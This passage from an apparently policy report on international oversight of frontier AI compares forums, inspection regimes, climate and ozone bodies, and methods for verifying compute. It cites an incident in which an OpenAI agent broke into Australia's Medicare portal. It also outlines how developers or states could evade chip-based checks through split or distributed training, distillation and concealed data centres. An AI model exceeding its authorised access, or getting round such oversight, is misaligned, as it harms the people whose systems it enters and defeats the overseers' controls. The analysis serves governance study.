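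The choice of threshold would make a large difference. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an OpenAI agent had broken into a Chinese health portal as one broke into Medicare's, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning once the company knew, but Chan's might not have. Australia would have received no warning under either threshold, because the channel has only two members.

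Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as relations between the United States and China allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both cautious about cooperating. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks and build some confidence in the other. The new chip restrictions Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting support his view that rivalry will limit what the two can agree on.

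### Britain, the EU, India and Japan

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he wanted Britain to act as an "honest broker" and help draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI. He plans to make AI the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies. Britain has not signed the Call for Control. Burnham may think he can mediate more easily without committing to a design, and keeping Washington's goodwill also protects the access Britain's institute has to models.

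The EU's position is less settled. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the Call, but on 9 October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI systems (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if the EU wants an international body mainly for countries without such a law, but they would conflict if the body set rules that differ from the EU's own.

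India has leaned towards the American position. At the Delhi summit it signed a declaration with the United States that promised a global approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". It did not sign the Call either. India has shown it is willing to convene governments on AI by hosting a summit that produced a statement with 86 signatories, but that statement favoured voluntary, industry-led measures. Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi wants more technical exchange between countries on assessing risk, and stresses that they may monitor models in different ways.

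### The companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest in asking for international oversight. Their chief executives pressed for it at the Security Council in September, and both companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November.

Google and Meta have committed to less. They signed the White House accord but had not signed the Paris Call when Canada announced its own signature, BetaKit reports. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has backed Amodei's proposal to slow development until safety work and independent oversight can catch up, but he did not help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in an essay on 22 November that people could lose control of superintelligence and called on researchers to depart from the "default path". Neither man agreed to an international tester in these statements.

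Microsoft signed the Paris Call, and its president, Brad Smith, told the BBC in October that Britain was the best country to lead on global regulation. He may have meant that Britain should lead negotiations rather than host a body, but he chose a national government with its own testing institute, not the UN. Oweke complains that technology companies keep asking governments to work together on AI safety but don't participate meaningfully when governments discuss it at the UN.

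A company risks little by endorsing an institution that does not exist and that its own government opposes. Its response when a tester asks for an unreleased model is better evidence of consent. Anthropic had a long relationship with the British institute but stopped sharing its newest model when the White House asked. The request put Anthropic in a difficult position, but a UN body could expect the same result.

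Around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued in an open letter on 13 October that voluntary commitments were not enough. They asked for an international body with two narrow tasks, setting standards for containing AI models with advanced hacking skills and keeping a registry of significant incidents. Until such oversight exists, they wanted laboratories to follow strict containment standards and keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. A company could follow the containment standards without showing anyone its model, but independent overseers would need enough access to check that it had done so.

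### The forums outside the UN

Finland's President Stubb would personally prefer a body like the IAEA inside the UN, according to DCNews, a Romanian outlet relaying a Politico interview. But he wants to keep the options open so that nobody rejects the idea only because the body would be under the UN. DCNews took this as a reference to Trump's reluctance about the UN. Norway's Jonas Gahr Støre also compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, Anews reports, but he hoped that the G7 (seven wealthy democracies, including the United States) and Britain's G20 presidency would take up the subject, since both groups are more focused than the UN.

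The Paris Call is the most developed of the outside initiatives. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, together with ten companies and four civil society groups. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), which relays a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, lists Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral, Canada's Cohere, Japan's Sakana AI and Hugging Face among the companies. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models, clear responsibilities for everyone involved, and systems for sharing information and early warnings.

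The companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to be able to shut their systems down when something goes wrong. The tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory would list the non-sensitive results. The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties (Libnanews, 2026). Burnham and Takaichi took part in the launch meeting but did not join the six states that signed.

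National AI institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Finlay considers one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits. Its members can agree on what to measure and how, which helps institutes without access to unreleased models run better tests on released ones. But members cannot promise one another such access, because their governments or companies may withdraw it.

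The table compares these forums, along with the OECD, the bilateral channel and WAICO, as they stood on 1 December 2026.

| Forum | Who takes part | What participants can do through it | Main weakness for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | National AI institutes | Develop and compare tests | Access to models still depends on each institute's own arrangements |
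| Paris Call | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups at launch | Build a common testing framework and share warnings | No penalties; the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed at launch |
| G7 | Seven wealthy democracies, including the United States | Agree on common positions in a small group | China is absent |
| G20 | Leading economies, including the United States, China and India | Win both rivals' support for a common text | No staff of its own to test or inspect |
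| OECD | Mostly wealthy countries, including the United States | Agree on definitions and track public incidents | China is not a member; no right to examine models |
| US-China channel | Two governments | Warn each other of serious incidents, once it works | Everyone else depends on what the two choose to share |
| WAICO | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Cooperate on skills and practical projects, once it works | The United States is absent; testing is not a stated priority |

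The G20 is the only small forum in the table where the United States, China, India, Britain and the EU all sit together. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at its summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, shortly before Britain takes over the presidency. The G20 is therefore a plausible place to agree on the purpose of a safety body, but it could not run one. Its members would have to give the work to the national institutes, an existing organisation or a new one.

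### Can a coalition start without them?

An AI safety body could do some useful work without the United States and China, although sceptics say it would be pointless. Their argument assumes that nearly all of the serious danger comes from systems under those two governments, which is close to true of frontier models today. It also assumes that the body could do nothing useful about those systems without the two governments' permission, but only part of the work requires it.

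Scientists and engineers in other countries can assess published evidence, write standards and test released models without permission from the United States or China. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish many of their models for anyone to download, so testers can examine those closely without the developer's help. Governments can also report attacks on their computers to a shared registry, but it would include only the attacks they notice, and Australia did not notice the Medicare breach.

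Testing models before release is harder without the American and Chinese governments, because it needs the developer's cooperation and, as Britain found, the home government's tolerance. A coalition could not verify data centres in the United States or China without their consent. If it concealed this gap, it could do harm, because the public might take its approval of a few European and Canadian models as a sign that the most capable systems were safe too.

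Supporters reply that a coalition could begin now and draw the two powers in later. Stubb told Politico that guardrails would be in the interest of both China and the United States. For his plan to work, the coalition has to offer something outsiders want, such as access to a large market or early warning of attacks. Its members have to stay together when a larger country offers one of them a better deal. And the AI companies' home governments have to let them cooperate, or decide that stopping them would be too damaging.

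The last condition is the most doubtful. Suppose an American developer earns $10 billion a year in coalition countries, which announce that they will ban any model their testers have not examined before release. Outside testing would cost the developer $100 million a year, so it would normally accept. If Washington then forbade early access, as it briefly did for Britain, the developer could not comply with both Washington and the coalition. It would ask the White House to relent, and the result would depend on whether the president objected more to losing the exports than to the foreign tests. Meanwhile, the coalition's own hospitals and businesses would lose access to the model, and their complaints might split the coalition before Washington relented.

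Some evidence suggests that outsiders can be persuaded. American companies signed the Paris Call although their government did not, but the text carried no penalties. British lobbying restored access within weeks, but as an exception for Britain rather than a right for others. Winning American support may also require weaker terms. At the Delhi summit, the United States signed only a statement that left AI regulation voluntary. A coalition that weakened its tests to attract the United States might no longer serve its purpose.

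The present signatories also cannot yet be called a coalition with much bargaining power. The EU would probably contribute the most important market, but Virkkunen's confidence in the AI Act suggests that the EU may prefer to use its market power through its own law. Britain has the strongest testing institute but has kept its distance from both texts. Japan wants room for different national approaches.

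It is hard to choose a host that would attract both powers. The UN's name would help to answer China's complaint about exclusive clubs but would put off an American administration that rejects global governance. A club of American allies would have the opposite problem. This is a practical reason to follow Stubb's advice and settle the body's tasks before its host. National institutes could start by agreeing on common tests and a form for reporting incidents, which the UN, the G20 or the two powers' own channel could later adopt.

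An AI body would have to offer more in return for inspections. The IAEA's founders could offer access to civilian nuclear technology, but a coalition without the leading AI developers or control of the best chips would have much less to offer.

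## What does the record of inspection bodies show?

Governments have created permanent inspection bodies for nuclear material and chemical weapons, but abandoned an attempt to create one for biological weapons. The cases differ in what states got for admitting inspectors, where inspectors may go, what they found or missed, and what happened to states that broke the rules. Anyone designing a body to verify AI commitments has to settle the same four points for a technology that is harder to count than nuclear material or weapons.

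### The Baruch Plan

The UN's first attempt at inspection failed within a year. In March 1946 an American committee proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most areas of atomic energy, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. The Y-12 National Security Complex, a US nuclear weapons plant, notes in its history that the planners thought inspecting and policing other people's plants was a poor means of control. Los Alamos National Laboratory explains that they also worried that an authority that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats. The same reasoning favours giving an AI inspectorate its own researchers.

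Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN that June, added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later that governments should ban nuclear weapons first, discuss compliance afterwards and keep the veto. The United States refused to give up its bombs until controls were in place. On 31 December, ten of the twelve members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

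A different version of the Baruch Plan would probably have failed too. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on Stalin's papers, which include his approval in November 1946 of a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb fifteen months earlier, and Gromyko concluded decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. Stalin could safely endorse inspectors because he could veto what they did. Public support for AI oversight from Washington or Beijing likewise deserves caution until it includes a right of entry for inspectors.

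### The bargain behind the IAEA

Accascina takes hope from the founding of the IAEA. In 1953 an arrangement between the United States and the Soviet Union looked politically impossible, yet the agency existed four years later. He argues that this happened because both governments had decided they would rather see each other's activities than guess at them.

The IAEA of 1957 asked far less of the two powers than Baruch had, since it did not restrict their weapons. Its first safeguards (checks that nuclear material is used only for peaceful purposes) covered only research reactors and small power reactors, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. They became extensive after the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear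 material. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament.

The most heavily armed states thus arranged for all other states to be inspected. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes this as structural domination, because states without the weapons have little control over how the rules are enforced. An AI agreement on that pattern would exempt the United States and China, the two countries it would most need to inspect.

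### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Nuclear checks work because plutonium and enriched uranium are physical, scarce and measurable. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) calls accountancy the fundamental safeguards measure, and compares it to a business keeping track of its stock. It works roughly as follows:

1. The state divides each plant into material balance areas, zones with fixed points where operators measure whatever enters or leaves.
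2. It gives the IAEA an initial report of all the material it holds.
3. Operators record every change, and the state reports the changes within 30 days of the end of the month.
4. Periodically, the operators measure everything in the area to obtain a physical inventory.
5. They compare that inventory with the books. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF.
6. IAEA inspectors examine the records and take measurements of their own. Seals and cameras help them tell whether anyone has moved material between visits.

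The Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation for the fifth step:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning, X the material added, Y the material removed and PE the physical inventory at the end. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 180 kg. It should end the year with 520 kg. If operators find 517 kg, the MUF is 3 kg, which somebody has to explain.

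In an area that handles only sealed items, such as fuel rods, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero. Powders and liquids are harder to account for, because no measurement is exact and some material sticks to the pipes. If a plant processes 5,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5 per cent, 25 kg could go missing without exceeding the margin of error. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kg is enough for a bomb, so it also needs seals and cameras.

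The system can also protect trade secrets. According to Fischer, Szasz and Goldblat, a country can ask the IAEA to draw a separate balance area around a commercially sensitive part of a plant. Inspectors normally stay out of this "black box", but they can still measure what goes in and what comes out. AI companies that want to protect their models could ask for something similar.

All this takes a lot of routine work. In 2014 the IAEA received almost a million accounting entries from states and applied more than 23,000 seals (IAEA, 2015). In 2025 its inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field at more than 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

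### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Accounting can miss a secret programme because it covers only what the state declares. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and found it in order. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the Security Council forced it to open other sites, and inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including work at the research centre they had been visiting. They then helped to dismantle the programme, but they had gained access to the other sites only after a war and agreement among the Council's five permanent members.

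Inspectors therefore have to check that a declaration is complete as well as correct, a distinction that Nuclear Engineering International treats as basic to the IAEA's task. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol to help them do this. The protocol is voluntary, but states that accept it must declare much more, including research and the manufacture of key equipment. They must also let inspectors visit further locations at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. Inspectors made 78 such visits in 2014.

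Inspectors caught North Korea violating its nuclear commitments, but it still built a bomb. In 1992 it declared a small amount of plutonium, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had produced more. When the agency asked for a special inspection of two waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its main plutonium plants for some years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) correctly cites the case as evidence that the IAEA can detect violations, but detection only delayed North Korea's bomb.

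The IAEA learned of secret enrichment facilities in Iran in the early 2000s, after an exile group had publicly named one of them. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, sanctions followed, and a 2015 agreement limited enrichment to 3.67 per cent. The agreement later collapsed, and the IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. If enriched further, that would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's usual measure.

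Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there on the 13th. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Another war began in February 2026. Inspectors have since visited the Bushehr power station but none of the other key facilities, and on 13 November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). This gap in the evidence does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

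The board had referred Iran to the Security Council again in September. When the Council met in October, Russia and China voted against putting Iran on the agenda. They lost because procedural votes are not subject to veto, but either could veto a binding order. In Vienna on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). The United States had bombed the sites they wanted inspected. A government that expects air strikes has a strong reason to hide its nuclear material. The compute treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would give countries that refused to join the same reason to hide their AI projects, because members could directly disrupt those projects.

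### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is an independent treaty body with a cooperation agreement with the UN. Its founding treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, came into force in 1997. The convention treats its members more equally than the NPT does, because all of them, including the great powers, give up chemical weapons. Members also restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members.

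Inspectors watched eight countries destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline. Inspectors also visit civilian chemical plants to check that nobody is making weapons there. The chemical industry helped work out the rules, and its companies have operated under inspection for almost thirty years. These plant inspections are the best precedent for inspecting private AI companies.

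As with Iraq, the problem was what states left out of their declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and under threat of American air strikes, and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. OPCW staff doubted Syria's declaration for years but could not settle the matter while Bashar al-Assad's government obstructed them. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Russia had already used its Security Council veto to end a joint UN-OPCW investigation.

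Inspectors could confirm their suspicions only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government opened the sites. In May 2026 they found a large quantity of undeclared weapons, and in August they verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria has also handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. The OPCW restored Syria's voting rights in July (Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026)). Russia's ambassador nonetheless told the Security Council in September that Moscow had "reasonable doubts" about the findings against Assad (The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026)).

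The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No member has ever asked for one. Governments may fear that they would have to reveal how they knew where to look, that inspectors would find nothing, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return. An equally strong right of entry in an AI treaty could also go unused, especially if only governments could invoke it.

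### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has 189 members, but it has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

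Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed. Members of the convention can still take a complaint to the Security Council, where a permanent member may veto it.

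The American objections had some technical basis. A laboratory can grow a dangerous stock from a tiny sample, using equipment that vaccine makers also use, so keeping a tally of the material would not be useful. The threats have also multiplied, and *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that any new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and attacks on agriculture.

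A UN mechanism older than the OPCW lets the Secretary-General send experts to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons, but it does not allow routine inspections of laboratories beforehand. On 20 October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states called for a review of the mechanism's rules, which the General Assembly approved in 1990 (Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026)).

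### Counting chips

AI chips are somewhat like plutonium because they are physical objects. A trained model is more like a microbe because its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are a file that anyone with access can copy without removing the original.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Baker's 2023 argument that the problem is manageable if inspectors concentrate on hardware and engineers develop the methods early enough. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, find that new chips would be fairly easy to track. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing them.

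Existing chips are a bigger problem. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million to an owner. The other 4.5 million, more than a fifth, are the AI equivalent of material unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could reduce that number to around a million. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch had identified sites holding only 15 per cent of the chips, although it looked only for large sites and used public sources. A treaty would add declarations by governments, and inspectors would then look for anything missing from them.

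Whether they could find a hidden data centre depends on its size. The table gives sizes in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last two columns are calculated for the lowest and highest training limits in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, assuming 10¹⁵ calculations per second per chip.

| Hidden site | Power | Outward signs | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
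|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips | About 100 MW | Very large cooling equipment | Yes, and it is difficult to conceal | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 10,000 chips | About 10 MW | Cooling plant too big for the building | Mostly, unless the owner conceals it | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 1,000 chips | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital | Unreliably | 12 days | 32 years |
| 100 chips | About 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | No | 4 months | 320 years |

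The choice of limit therefore matters more than the quality of the satellites. In little more than a day, a concealed site of 10,000 chips could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ calculations per training run that Scher and colleagues want. A site small enough to escape notice would need years to exceed a limit of 10²⁷, but better algorithms would make a limit that high less useful every year.

The detection figures are uncertain because they rest largely on one study, whose software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed the four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better, but they do not examine legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other.

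### What inspectors could verify now

Inspectors need to know what chips are doing as well as where they are, because the same chips can answer customers' questions or train a banned model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling what chips do. Physical inspection is ready now, as are checks on power use and cloud companies' billing records, although these checks give only a rough picture. Software has recognised AI training from such signals with 95 per cent accuracy, but that was in cooperative data centres, and nobody has tested it systematically against operators who try to fool it.

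Other methods are new but nearly ready for use. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes checking a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second proves the chip is within 150 kilometres, provided the reply comes from that chip. Someone trying to cheat can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. The method is much less intrusive than a visit, but it does not show what the chip is doing.

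The tools that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least ready. These include tamper-resistant meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to put them into enough chips. He thinks the controls need to meet only the IAEA's standard, under which a seal has to reveal tampering even if it can't prevent it.

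Developers may find ways around the hardware checks in the meantime. They could divide a training run among several cloud companies, or spread it over ordinary internet connections, as start-ups have already done with models far smaller than the most advanced ones. They could also train a large model in secret and use it to teach a smaller one that stays under the limit. Fine-tuning, which changes an existing model through further training, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computing power. Inspectors also cannot certify that every copy of a model has been deleted.

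Checks would be far more intrusive if an agreement restricted research or use as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers scanning users' requests and models' outputs for signs of banned work. Users could disguise their requests, and the scans would cover only chips inspectors had already found.

Under an agreement made today, inspectors could credibly verify a cap on very large training runs at known sites, but not that a model is safe. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on training as a substitute partly because AI safety is too poorly understood for inspectors to check directly. Chip inspectors would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because every machine at OpenAI's data centres could have been in its proper place while the agent was inside the Australian portal.

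### Can partial verification still work?

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that an IAEA for AI without an equivalent of material accounting would copy the institution but not its means of detecting violations. One reply is that inspectors can deter violations without catching every violator. Suppose a company could gain $3 billion from a secret training run but would lose $20 billion if caught, because suppliers would stop selling it chips. It should be deterred once the chance of being caught exceeds 15 per cent. Three independent methods that each catch 30 per cent of violations would together catch 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) relies on combining methods in this way, and includes protection for whistleblowers against their own governments.

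The calculation works better for companies than for states. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide the balance of power may accept almost any risk of being caught, as North Korea did to get nuclear weapons. The detection methods may not be independent, since an underground site could be hidden from both satellites and heat sensors. The penalty also has to be credible, and in Syria and North Korea it was not severe enough to make either government change course. A body that controlled access to chips could make a stronger threat than the OPCW ever could, but only while chip production stays concentrated.

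Partial checks can also mislead. Iraq's clean inspection record before 1991 gave people false reassurance. An AI inspectorate would reduce that danger by stating with each finding how much of the world's computing power it had been able to examine.

Even so, inspectors gave early warning about North Korea, precisely estimated Iran's stockpile, and verified the destruction of most of the world's declared chemical weapons. By contrast, no one inspects for biological weapons, and a member of the treaty banning them ran a vast secret programme for most of two decades.

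### The bodies that never existed

The record has a selection problem because it includes only inspection bodies that governments agreed to create. The IAEA and the OPCW exist because the great powers wanted them, or at least tolerated them. Atomic planners in 1946 and biological weapons negotiators in 2001 also had detailed designs, but the bodies they proposed were never created, so they have no inspections to judge. Estimating an AI inspectorate's chances from the IAEA and the OPCW alone will therefore overstate how likely governments are to agree to one.

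The record is also biased in the other direction, because violations become well known and deterrence leaves little evidence. Some governments may have decided against a secret weapons programme because inspectors might find it, and they have no reason to say so. Three cases are too few to correct for either bias.

The most informative comparison may be between chemical and biological weapons, because the United States accepted inspectors for chemical weapons in the 1990s but refused them for biological weapons in 2001. Chemical weapons involved tonnes of material, whereas a biological weapon could start from a vial. The chemical industry had also agreed to the visits, while American officials expected biological inspections to reveal more secrets than violations. A treaty limited to large data centres would resemble the chemical case if AI companies accepted the visits, but one that tried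 to control every copy of a model would be closer to the biological case.

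## What does the record of scientific and standard-setting bodies show?

Governments can agree on a scientific report or a safety standard without admitting inspectors, and they have used the UN system for both since the 1940s. The results vary widely. Countries have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but carbon dioxide emissions have kept rising through six rounds of climate reports that governments approved.

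### Climate science by consensus

The UN's weather agency and its environment programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Like the AI Panel, it does no research of its own, but its members are governments, 195 of them. In each assessment cycle, unpaid scientists write three long reports, on the causes of climate change, on its effects and how to adapt to them, and on ways to limit it. The current cycle has 664 authors, according to UA.News' *Науковці IPCC продовжать роботу над звітами попри глухий кут*. Each report goes through four rounds:

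1. Experts review the first draft.
2. The authors revise it, and experts and governments review the second draft.
3. Governments comment on the final draft.
4. Delegates go through a short summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus.

The 2021 report on the physical science drew more than 78,000 comments, and the authors had to answer every one.

Line-by-line approval lets governments remove what they dislike. In 2014 they cut several charts from a summary because the charts grouped countries' emissions by income, although the full report kept them. But a government that has approved a sentence finds it hard to dispute later. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, gives this approval as one reason the climate body's findings carry weight. Those findings have informed every major UN climate agreement for three decades and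 contributed to the 2015 promise to try to limit warming to 1.5°C. No government has committed itself to the AI Panel's reports by approving them line by line.

The IPCC's full assessments are slow. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* dates the sixth assessment cycle from October 2015 to March 2023, and the first of its three main reports appeared almost six years after the cycle began. The IPCC can work faster on a narrow question. Governments asked for a special report on warming of 1.5°C in December 2015 and had it by October 2018.

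The IPCC's current cycle began in July 2023, and governments still can't agree on when its reports should come out. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the group on physical science, told Reuters that governments usually settle this in "a matter of minutes". Most governments want all three reports in time for a review of climate action in November 2028. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and several others want to delay two of them until 2029. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) quotes Kenya's delegation calling a slower timetable a "great equaliser", because scientists in poorer countries need longer to publish research and review drafts.

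Critics suspect the oil producers in this group of stalling. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the talks for the Quakers' UN office, thought the blocking governments had genuine concerns about how climate models treat poorer countries. But she noted that small island states and many of the poorest countries, which have even fewer staff, had not complained about the workload. A meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to fail on this point. It overran, some small delegations had to leave for their flights, and the chair suspended it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). Almost 120 authors then promised in an open letter to continue the work regardless.

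The AI Panel avoids this dispute because its founding resolution requires a report every year. It could lose that protection if the General Assembly, in its coming review, gave governments a plenary like the IPCC's.

When the IPCC published its first report in 1990, the world emitted about 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels and industry. In 2024 it emitted more than 37 billion. Emissions might have risen faster without the reports, and the IPCC, like the AI Panel, has no mandate to tell governments what to do. The AI Panel has existed for less than a year, but there is no obvious reason to expect developers or governments to follow its findings more readily than governments followed the IPCC's.

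### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in May 1985. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later, before researchers had fully established what caused the hole.

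The first limits would only have halved CFC production by the end of the century, but the negotiators made them easy to tighten. At least every four years, expert panels report on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics. The technology panel includes engineers from industry, who can tell governments which uses of a chemical already have a substitute. Members can then adjust the limit on any listed chemical without a new treaty. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed ones. The new limit binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notice. Adding a new chemical takes longer, because each country has to ratify the change.

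Other provisions led countries to join. Members may not trade the listed chemicals with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and richer members paid into a fund that covers the additional cost of switching.

In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed to stop making CFCs by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. They have now phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*. UN scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in about 2066.

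The treaty deserves only part of the credit. The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986 and could hope to sell the substitutes. The US government estimated that the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer skin cancers, would be more than a hundred times the cost. Some economists argue that the first cuts went little further than the main producers would have gone anyway. That argument is less convincing for the complete phase-out, and for developing countries, where demand for refrigerators was growing.

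Scientists could also detect violations without visiting a factory. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for about six years, although countries declared almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell.

AI has some of the conditions that helped in Montreal, but lacks the most important ones:

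| Condition | Ozone treaty | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to measure | Listed chemicals, in tonnes | Computing power is countable; dangerous abilities are much harder to define |
| Substitutes | Available within a few years for most uses | No known way to keep the useful abilities and remove the dangerous ones |
| Producers' interests | A few companies that could profit from the switch | A few companies that compete to release more capable models |
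| Military value | Little | Governments expect a large advantage |
| Detection from outside | Banned gases show up in air samples | Satellites may find large data centres but not what runs in them |
| Trade pressure | Non-members lose access to the chemicals | Possible while a few countries control advanced chips |

An AI treaty could most usefully copy the Montreal Protocol's adjustable limit. Suppose governments capped training runs at 10²⁵ calculations, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. After two years, a developer could stay well within the cap and still produce the kind of model governments had meant to prevent, using 10²⁵ ÷ 3², or about 10²⁴, calculations. If every change needed ratification, the limit would always be out of date. Under the Montreal rule, members could lower it within months. But they would have to vote for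 tighter limits while their own companies pressed for looser ones, whereas CFC producers had already begun to support tighter limits.

### Aviation standards and audits

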